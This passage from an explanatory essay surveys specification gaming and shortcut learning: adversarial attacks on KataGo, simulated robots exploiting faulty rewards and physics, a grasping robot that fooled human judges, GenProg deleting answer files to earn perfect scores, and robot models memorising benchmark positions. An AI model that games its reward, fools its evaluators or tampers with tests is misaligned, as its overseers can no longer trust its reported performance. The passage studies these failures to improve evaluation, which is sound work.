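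Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same public server, a version of KataGo run by somebody else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anybody. Others have since used such attacks against several other leading Go programs.

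The adversary itself transferred less well. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack well enough to adapt it to other opponents, and he beat Leela Zero too. He already knew a great deal about Go, so this is not a fair comparison of how quickly people and networks learn.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

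In December 2022, after an early version of this research appeared, KataGo's developers began to train it against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new KataGo network using just 32 visits won all 50 test games against the original adversary. After further training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

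Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. In the table, "nine rounds" is a program they repeatedly trained against new adversaries, and "transformer" is a program with a different type of network.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
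| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new and did not involve a ring. KataGo makes a move that allows the adversary to capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary uses the delay to revive a group that had seemed dead. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, and the exchange would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack became much less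 effective as KataGo searched more, so it is weaker evidence of a lasting problem than the cyclic attacks are.

The nine-round defence made attacks on KataGo harder but not impossible. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved program. With a modest amount of search, each version of the program usually beat all the adversaries it had already met. The final version still lost often to the last adversary, which used 26% as much computing power as the program. The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had played none of the intermediate versions. Using less than 5% of the program's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

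It also made the network weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the one that had been through nine rounds.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had suggested that its convolutional network might cause the weakness. This type of network works from small areas of the board, so it might evaluate a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly compare distant parts of the board. The program played at the level of top humans when given enough search, but still lost to cyclic attacks. They report that other researchers found a hybrid of the two designs more resistant, though still vulnerable.

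This makes self-play the more likely cause, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Every program Tseng and colleagues tested learned by self-play, so the fault could also lie in deep learning more generally. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, and they propose it as future work.

Most of the computing power in such training goes into finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much as the defence did in the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, MADRID, that searches for situations an agent handles badly and doesn't need to train an adversary to do so. If a method like this worked on Go, developers would have enough computing power to defend against many more attacks.

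Researchers have applied a similar idea to networks that learn a game by predicting the next move in game records. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), one attacker chooses whichever legal move makes the network most likely to reply with an illegal one. This tests whether the network has learned the rules or only which moves usually follow one another. KataGo doesn't make illegal moves, because it chooses only among legal ones.

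### How general is KataGo's ability at Go?

The comparison between KataGo and people is not entirely fair, because the adversary played about a million games against a KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. No person would play that many games, and most would change their play after losing a few large groups in the same way. But people also have blind spots, and a program trained on a million games against one person who never adapted might well find mistakes that the person always makes.

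Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that partly answers this objection. Suppose an all-knowing observer could pause a game and let a person of ordinary skill make a few of the program's decisions, without telling the person what happens later. If the person would consistently and deliberately do much better, the program is not "human-robust". KataGo fails this standard because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring or decline to offer the gift. KataGo could likewise improve a few decisions in almost any game between people, so the standard doesn't show that people play better overall. It does show that KataGo's errors are not just the ones any strong player might make.

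KataGo can't simply have memorised positions, because Go has about 10¹⁷² of them and the program trained on roughly 57 million games. Its skill at ordinary play is local generalisation, but over an enormous range.

Researchers still rely on KataGo's strength. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses the program to estimate who controls each part of the board and to measure how tense a position is. These measurements changed little when the researchers varied how much KataGo searched. They tested this on games KataGo had played against itself, which is reasonable for studying ordinary play but unlikely to reveal a problem with rings of stones.

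KataGo does not reliably recognise that a group without enough liberties is in danger, a simple idea that amateurs apply to groups of any shape. Its trained judgement works on the usual shapes but fails on large rings. Adding examples of rings to its training improved its defence against those examples, but the attack worked again with variations that a person would solve in the same way, such as a ring of a different size or with different stones inside it.

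That makes the Go results better evidence for Chollet's argument than the CoinRun results. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels largely corrected the agents' behaviour, while KataGo's weakness persisted through more than a year of targeted practice. The weakness also can't be blamed on the objective, because the designers wanted the program to win. But the defended programs did become harder to beat, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make attacks impractical to find. They also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

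The attacks show that KataGo's skill was narrower than its results suggested, even within Go. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they trained an opponent to look for them. The attacks are weaker evidence about whether mastering one game brings researchers closer to general intelligence, since KataGo's developers only set out to build a strong Go program.

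## Simulated robots: flipped blocks, false grasps and faulty physics

KataGo practised the real game of Go, but robots often train in a simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. Researchers use simulators because practice on a physical arm is slow and wears out the hardware. They then have to get both the reward and the physics right, and a robot can learn to exploit a mistake in either.

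### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for stacking the bricks, so the researchers added shaping rewards for the earlier stages.

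One of these paid 0.25 for grasping the first brick. The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, which the researchers thought was possible only if the arm was holding it. But in one version they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick over. If b is the height of the brick's underside, the faulty reward was

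grasp reward = 0.25 if b ≥ 3 cm, and 0 otherwise

Flipping a brick turns its underside upwards. If the brick is 4 cm tall, for example, this raises the underside's height, b, from 0 to 4 cm without the robot grasping the brick.

Krakovna and colleagues list some conditions that a fuller description of stacking would need. The table adds such conditions one at a time, and the last is not on their list. Here t and T are the heights of the top faces of the first and second bricks, and d is the horizontal distance between their centres.

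| Condition added | Loophole it closes | What still earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| b ≥ 3 cm | Leaving the brick as it was | Flipping the brick |
| t > b | Flipping the brick | Holding it upright anywhere in the air |
| d close to 0 | Holding it away from the second brick | Holding it above the second brick |
| b = T | Holding it too high | Holding it in place and never letting go |
| Gripper not touching the brick | Never letting go | A stack, though perhaps a crooked one |

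Each condition also makes the reward harder to earn by accident. With all five, the arm is again rewarded only for a finished stack, which it completed too rarely to learn from.

Stacking the bricks could earn more reward than flipping one. With the published reward values, and ignoring any discount for delay, an arm that flipped the brick immediately would collect at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 points, while an arm that stacked the bricks after 50 steps would collect 100 points, 1 for each remaining step. The arm probably flipped the brick because flipping was easier to discover than stacking, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which circled because circling scored more than finishing.

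Popov and colleagues also avoided the problem by starting attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack. The arm then often started close to success, so a reward for the finished stack was enough. This method needs a working controller or a human demonstrator. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated attempts, so the flip came from a correctable mistake in one reward.

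### The false grasp

Instead of writing a reward, designers can have people judge the robot's behaviour. In the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two clips of one or two seconds and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to assign a reward to each moment of a clip. If the rewards in the two clips add up to A and B, the model's estimate of the probability that a person will prefer the first is

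P = eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ)

Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the robot's policy learns to maximise the reward the model predicts.

This works well for behaviour that people can recognise but struggle to define. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

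The post also describes a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot was scored on the judges' predicted approval, which did not require the gripper to touch the object. In a flat image, a gripper in front of an object can look much like a gripper around it. If people approve of both, the reward model has no basis for scoring the real grasp higher, and the real grasp is harder to perform.

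More comparisons might not have helped. Christiano and colleagues allow for human error by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time, and random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. But most people looking at the same picture will misjudge depth in the same way, so their errors are systematic. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

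Evaluators approved positions that looked like grasps, and training reinforced those positions. The robot could therefore "trick the evaluators", in the post's words, without any notion of a judge.

Judges can correct some faults if they keep watching as the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Judges could have marked this down in later comparisons, but they would not have corrected the false grasp, because it looked right to them.

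### Creatures that exploited faulty physics

Many of the best-known stories about simulated robots come from digital evolution, in which a program generates random designs, scores them with a "fitness function", and makes altered copies of the best ones. The fitness function serves the same purpose as a reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers in the field.

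In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and tried to breed fast swimmers. His simulator advanced time in short steps using Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The errors this causes are small for slow movements but accumulate for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

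A standard textbook case shows how much speed matters. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should keep the same energy forever. Under Euler's method, its energy is multiplied at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates and Δt is the length of a step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains about 10% in energy over 1,000 steps. If it oscillates ten times as fast, its energy grows about 21,000-fold.

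Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem when they evolved soft robots built from small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and the lowest cells could sink into the ground between time steps. The simulator then pushed these cells back up, which made the robots vibrate across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum number of cells, changed how the simulator set its time steps, and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

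Sims and Cheney wanted creatures that moved well, and rewarding speed was reasonable. Their experiments tacitly assumed that a body can't gain energy from nothing, but the simulators did not always enforce this.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that could jump, but they exploited his measure of jumping, and did so again after he changed it. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored them by how high the block that started nearest the ground rose. The next creatures had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved the recorded jump nearly tenfold.

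Krcah's case fits Chollet's argument better than the flipped brick does, because fixing one shortcut led to another. But his case involved only two rounds, and repairs sometimes work. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

### Why such policies fail on real machines

A real robot that twitched like Sims's swimmers would gain no free energy, because the error that produced it exists only in the software. A simulator that is accurate for nearly every movement can still mislead designers, because training selects for high scores whatever their cause. For example, a simulator might give the correct distance for 999 of 1,000 possible gaits, the best of which covers 2 metres. If the remaining gait covers 5 metres in simulation but goes nowhere in reality, training will select it.

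Most failures have more ordinary causes. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between errors in the simulated physics, training that leaves out objects or positions the robot will meet, and success checks that accept attempts that would fail in reality. It recommends looking for physics errors by sending the same commands to the simulated and real robots and comparing what they do. Small errors can grow during a task because each movement starts from wherever the last one left the robot.

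A common remedy, called domain randomisation, is to train the policy in many versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as friction, weight and delay, so that it has to score well on average across all of them. A trick that depends on an exact friction value will fail in most versions, so training is less likely to keep it. But the policy can still exploit a fault that every version shares. Varying the friction would not have stopped Sims's swimmers if all the versions had used Euler's method.

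### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used this remedy to train a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the neural network had to carry out the movements without dropping the cube. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8), and the cube weighed from 36 to 158 grams. The researchers also added random forces to stand in for physical effects the simulator left out.

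They automated the choice of ranges. Training began with a single simulator matched to the real hand. A program then repeatedly set one quantity, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The program widened the range if the policy did well enough and narrowed it if the policy did badly.

The researchers first measured the effect on an easier task, turning a block to a series of requested positions. The table gives the average number of successes in a row, with a maximum of 50.

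| How the ranges were set | Simulated hand | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy trained with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation than the one trained for the same time with automatically set ranges, but far worse on the real hand. Anyone choosing by simulated score would have picked the policy that worked worse on the real hand. Each result on the real hand comes from only ten trials, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

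For the Rubik's cube, the researchers had the robot hand scramble a solved cube instead of solving a scrambled one, which is equally difficult. The chosen scramble was unusually long, taking 43 successful movements, each of which turned a face or flipped the whole cube. The best policy completed half of the scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%.

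Those results also relied on a special cube with sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the system had to work out the angles from camera images, it completed half of the scramble in two trials and never finished it.

The hand's ability to adjust is more relevant to Chollet's argument than its success rate. Its network had a memory, and in simulated tests the hand flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after practice than on its first attempt. When the researchers disabled a finger joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then declined. A separate program could predict from the network's memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained the network to record size.

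Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the simulators varied too much for the network to memorise a solution to each, so it learned to work out the physics as it went. This resembles Chollet's explanation of how natural selection produced adaptable brains. The reward was narrow and fixed, but the training conditions varied so much that adjusting to them was the easier solution. Even after practice equivalent to about 13,000 years, though, the hand adapted only to changes in how the cube and its own joints behaved, and it could not have used this ability to learn a different task.

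### How well simulation-trained robots transfer now

Robots trained in simulation now do nearly as well in reality on some tasks. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) reports on a flexible arm moved by tendons, and *Splat2Act* (2026) on a mobile robot trained in a digital reconstruction of an office. The robot in *SimRetract* (2026) takes over from a surgeon in handling a retractor, the instrument that holds a surgical wound open. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares plain randomisation of simulator settings with a method that uses large pretrained models to guide the choice of settings.

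| Study | Task | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* | Grasping | 73% | 76% |
| *Splat2Act* | Picking up objects in an office | 67% | 64% |
| *SimRetract*, full system | Grasping a retractor | 94% | 90% |
| *SimRetract*, without image mask | Grasping a retractor | 88% | 22% |
| *DexSim2Real*, plain randomisation | Stacking | 89% | 58% |
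| *DexSim2Real*, guided settings | Stacking | 93% | 86% |

The retractor robot normally uses a mask that picks out the instrument in the camera image. Removing the mask reduced performance by 6 percentage points in simulation and 68 in reality, so the simulated test greatly understated how much the real robot depended on it.

Other results are much worse. In *DEXTERA* (2026), 88% of movements that had succeeded in simulation also worked when researchers replayed them on a real robot. But policies trained only in simulation, which must choose each movement from sensor readings, succeeded on the real robot only 16% to 37% of the time on average, depending on the training method. The best model in *AffordSim* (2026) succeeded in 25% of real attempts. The researchers think the tasks themselves were the main difficulty, because the same tasks had been hard in simulation. *ARSTAG* (2026) reports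 success rates of 57.5% to 77.5% for its better method on seven grasping and stacking tasks, but stacking small blocks and inserting screws remained difficult.

These figures do not give a typical rate of transfer, because each team chose its own tasks and many of the tests were small. The grasping result for the flexible arm comes from 21 real attempts, and the simulated figure for the office robot from 12. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, adds that two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures may be much more serious than others.

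### What the anecdotes can and cannot show

Stories like those of the brick and the swimmers prove that training can exploit a faulty reward or simulator, and they show how, but they can't show how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories in what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The same stories could have come from a field where one experiment in ten goes wrong or one in ten thousand. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose a set of experiments before knowing the results and inspect every trained policy, including those with unremarkable scores.

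Anecdotes also change in the retelling. In a DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the arm was rewarded for the height of the brick's underside, which suggests that greater height earned more. In the comments under a copy of the post, a reader asked why the arm had not put the brick upside down on top of the other one. A co-author replied that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm. The post also credits the false grasp to Christiano and colleagues' paper, which does not mention it.

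### Do simulator bugs matter outside simulators?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that similar exploits could occur in the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. They trace the exploits to false assumptions by the designers, who make assumptions about the real world too. In their hypothetical example, the designers of a system that directs road traffic assume that the routing software has no security holes. A capable enough system might find one and use it to raise its score.

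That example is hypothetical, but Lehman and colleagues describe real ones. In one, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two electrical signals apart. It worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When he disconnected parts that seemed to have no function, it performed worse. Although Thompson used no simulator, he tested the circuit under only one set of conditions.

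In another experiment, a program called GenProg evolved changes to faulty software in order to repair it. GenProg scored each version by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every version perfect marks. The designers had not considered that a version might alter the answers.

Real hardware removes some exploits, since a physical machine can't gain energy from a calculation error. It also makes others harder to find, because a physical robot can't make millions of attempts. But the rewards for real robots still come from cameras, sensors and software, and designers can be wrong about what those record.

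## Robot arms: high benchmark scores from memorised movements

The simulated arm that flipped its brick learned by trial and error and exploited a faulty reward. Many robot arms now learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, which leaves no reward to exploit. These arms can still take a shortcut by learning where an object usually is instead of looking for it. Models that do this have scored highly on the most widely used benchmark for such robots.

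### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on demonstrations of robots doing tasks. They hope the earlier training will help the model handle objects and instructions that the robot data don't cover.

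The network divides each camera image into patches, typically 256, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also converts the instruction into tokens, then predicts a short sequence of movements from all the tokens. The arm carries out some or all of these movements, and the cycle repeats with new images.

OpenVLA, released in 2024, picks its movements from a fixed set of codes, much as a language model picks its next word. π0 and its successor π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, use a method called flow matching. During training, the developers mix a demonstrated movement with random noise, and the network learns to predict the difference between the two. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and turns it into a movement over a few steps.

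With either method, training makes the predicted movements resemble the demonstrated ones. If a bowl is in the same place in every demonstration, a network can imitate them equally well by finding the bowl in the image or by always reaching for that place. As with the stars and moons, the training data doesn't favour the solution the designers wanted.

### The LIBERO benchmark

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its creators presented it in 2023 as a benchmark for knowledge transfer in lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should benefit from the earlier ones, but VLA researchers mostly use it to compare success rates. They train a model on demonstrations of the tasks, then usually give it 50 attempts at each. *See What Matters* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the four standard groups of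 ten tasks, called suites, as designed to test spatial understanding, object recognition, goal-directed behaviour and planning over long tasks.

By 2025 the best models succeeded in about 97% of attempts on the LIBERO benchmark. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and condition for success as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye. LIBERO therefore measures local generalisation over a far narrower range than CoinRun, whose test levels had new layouts. A model can do very well on LIBERO with memorised movements.

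The tasks also seem to demand little visual detail, which would make LIBERO a weak test of vision. Feng and colleagues trained a version of π0 that passed on only 4 image tokens instead of 256. Each token can carry information from the whole image, so this version was not limited to four small patches, but it still had much less visual information to work with. Its average success on LIBERO rose slightly, from 94.4% to 95.5%.

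### Swapped, missing and moved objects

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, again with 50 attempts at each. They changed the objects' colour, texture or size, moved the objects, reworded the instructions, set different tasks, or changed the background and lighting.

In one task, the instruction was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle had usually been. When they put the bottle back and changed the instruction to "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm made almost the same movements as with the original instruction.

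The first and last of these failures are less damning than they appear. The demonstrations never included an impossible or meaningless instruction, so the model had no examples of stopping or asking for help. A person given a garbled request might also guess that it meant the usual job.

Moving the object is a fairer test, because the task is still possible and the instruction still makes sense. The gripper moved towards the object's old position even after small shifts. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the object was more than about 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units.

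Models also failed to combine tasks they had learned separately. One model could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

Zhou and colleagues summarise their results as a collapse from over 90% to 0.0%, but not every model started above 90% or fell to zero. OpenVLA's average on the original benchmark is usually given as 76.5%. With moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on the suite of goal-directed tasks, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Moving objects or changing the task caused the near-total failures, while the effect of a new background varied by model.

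The paper is also inconsistent about how the models respond to changes in the wording of instructions. Its introduction describes them as severely sensitive to small changes, but its results section describes them as apparently stable and attributes this to overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). A model that disregards the instruction should not be sensitive to its wording, so the two descriptions can't both hold for the same model and task.

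### Which information the models used

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated the possible causes more carefully. It tested seven kinds of change: to the layout of the objects, the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, and the image noise. The table gives success rates (%) for some of the models in its first set of tests.

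| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 92.5 |

The last four models score within three percentage points of one another on the original tasks, but their scores range from 4% to 60% when the camera moves. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but while some only turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, others moved it up to twice as far away or well round to one side. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a worse view of the objects. The drop when the arm's starting pose changes is harder to explain this way, because the scene is the same and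 the arm only has to begin its reach from somewhere else.

OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA. Much of its resistance to camera changes came from a second camera on the arm's wrist. That camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view changes little when someone moves the main camera.

The models used camera images rather than simply replaying stored movements. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, success fell almost to zero. Black images are unlike anything in training, which might alone have disrupted the models. But when they blacked out only the main camera, the three models they tested still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts, so the wrist camera was helping to guide the arm.

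Several models also coped well when the researchers added unfamiliar objects to the scene, but did much worse when the target object was in a new position. This suggests that they had learned which part of the scene mattered, but had tied their movements too closely to the target's usual position.

Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes, lowering success by 25 percentage points on average. To find out why, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on the suite meant to test object recognition, and did much worse only on the suite of long tasks. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the original object.

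So a model can score well on reworded instructions by ignoring them. A model that relies more on the instructions might even score lower, because an awkward rewording could cause it to take the wrong action. The score is weak evidence that a model follows instructions unless the researchers also check that a different instruction produces a different action.

### Why the camera angle can predict the task

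LIBERO's demonstrations are narrow, but VLAs also train on much larger collections. The largest open one, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million recorded episodes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 of its datasets and argued that the collection's structure encourages shortcuts.

Different laboratories collected this data in separate batches. Within a batch, the robot, room and camera usually stay much the same, and most batches contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. Only 165 of about 182,000 task instructions appear in more than one batch. A network can therefore identify the batch from the background or camera angle, which narrows down the task. Xing and colleagues asked three models trained on this data to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one batch. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only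 in a different batch.

They measure the strength of this link using information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Task entropy is 0 bits if a batch contains only one task, 1 bit if it contains two equally common tasks, and 2 bits if it contains four. Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about the task disappear when we learn the camera view.

Suppose there are two batches of equal size with no tasks or views in common, and that tasks and views are independent within each batch. Let u stand for the task and v for the view, with subscripts for the batches. The entropy of the task over both batches is

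H(u) = [H(u₁) + H(u₂)] ÷ 2 + 1

where the extra bit is the uncertainty about which batch the example comes from. The same formula holds for the view. Seeing the view reveals the batch and tells us nothing more about the task, so the mutual information is exactly 1 bit. Xing and colleagues divide it by the average of the two entropies to get a score between 0 and 1:

normalised mutual information = 2 × 1 ÷ [H(u) + H(v)] = 4 ÷ (C + 4)

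Here C is the sum of the four entropies within the batches, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

If each batch has one task and one view, C is 0 and the score is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. The view identifies the task, so a network doesn't need to read the instruction. If each batch has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the score is 4 ÷ 12 = 1/3. The shortcut still helps, because the view identifies the batch and so narrows eight tasks to four, but the network now needs the instruction or the objects to choose among them.

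The instruction could identify the batch just as well as the view does. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks favour the view because images differ more between batches than instructions do. In a simplified linear model, they show that the first training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to how strongly the feature varies with the correct action. If the views in two batches were ten times as far apart and nothing else changed, the first change to the view's weight would be about ten times as large.

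The link weakens if the batches share views or tasks, but to remove it, they have to share them in similar proportions. In Xing and colleagues' second formula, the link disappears once every view and task occurs in both batches, but that isn't true in general. Suppose one of two equal-sized batches uses the left camera 90% of the time and task A 90% of the time, independently, while the other uses each 10% of the time. Both batches contain every combination, yet 82% of left-camera images still come from task A.

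### Breaking the link between view and task

To test the explanation, Xing and colleagues built pairs of batches from LIBERO tasks in which an arm moves a bowl to a plate. In each pair, one batch combined certain camera angles with certain bowl positions, and the other combined different angles with different positions. After training, they swapped the combinations, so a model that relied on the camera angle would send the arm to the wrong place.

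The experiments used three models, including a π0 already trained on large robot datasets. When each batch covered a narrow range of views and the two ranges were far apart, the models relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually produced some successes. Using more bowl positions helped the two models that received instructions, but not the third, which used only images.

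More varied data can also make the problem worse. In one experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, so each view now identified a single task. Success with the swapped pairings fell to zero.

The team also produced the shortcut on a physical arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. After training on these demonstrations, π0 often moved the tissue bag when the view came from the left, even when instructed to move the snack bag.

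The researchers tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras, so that the batches had a task in common. The second used an image-generating model to produce a version of each picture from the opposite camera. People watched videos of the arm's attempts and gave each a shortcut score of 1 if the arm clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

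| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with views swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original two batches | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object seen from both cameras | 0.00 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten trials, and adding the third object added demonstrations as well as a link between the batches. But the generated images more than doubled the success rate without adding any new movements. This is good evidence that π0 could already carry out the right movement but had learned the wrong cue for choosing it.

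In another experiment, Xing and colleagues digitally swapped a banana and a watermelon between scenes. This also reduced reliance on the shortcut, in simulation and on the physical arm. They have not shown that such methods work on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, for which nobody has identified the cues that models use.

### Memorising models or a benchmark that rewards memorising

Zhou and colleagues conclude that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect memorisation. One could instead blame the benchmark and its training data, since a network trained with an object in only one place never had to learn to find it elsewhere. If so, better data should largely fix the problem.

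Fei and colleagues tested this by retraining OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations and running it on the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which has 10,030 altered tasks covering the seven kinds of change. It succeeded on 79.5% of tasks overall, compared with 67.9% for a version trained on standard LIBERO. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so the earlier failure there was mostly due to narrow data. But when the arm started in a different pose, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

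The new demonstrations also came from the software that produced the benchmark's changes, so the retrained model, like the CoinRun agents, was tested only on the kinds of variation covered in its training.

Models from 2026 have reached similar total scores without varied demonstrations. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model up to a minute of earlier video and has it write a sentence describing its current step before choosing a movement. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowMem, which stores the network's internal calculations from successful attempts and reuses them in similar situations. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models called JAM, which are trained to predict features of later camera images as well as movements.

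The totals below are not all comparable, because the training and the sets of test tasks differ.

| Model | LIBERO training data | Altered tasks tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Standard, one model per suite | 10,030 | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Standard, one model per suite | 10,030 | 69.6% |
| FlowMem | Standard, one model per suite | 10,030 | 77.3% |
| SimpleMemVLA | Standard | 10,030 | 78.4% |
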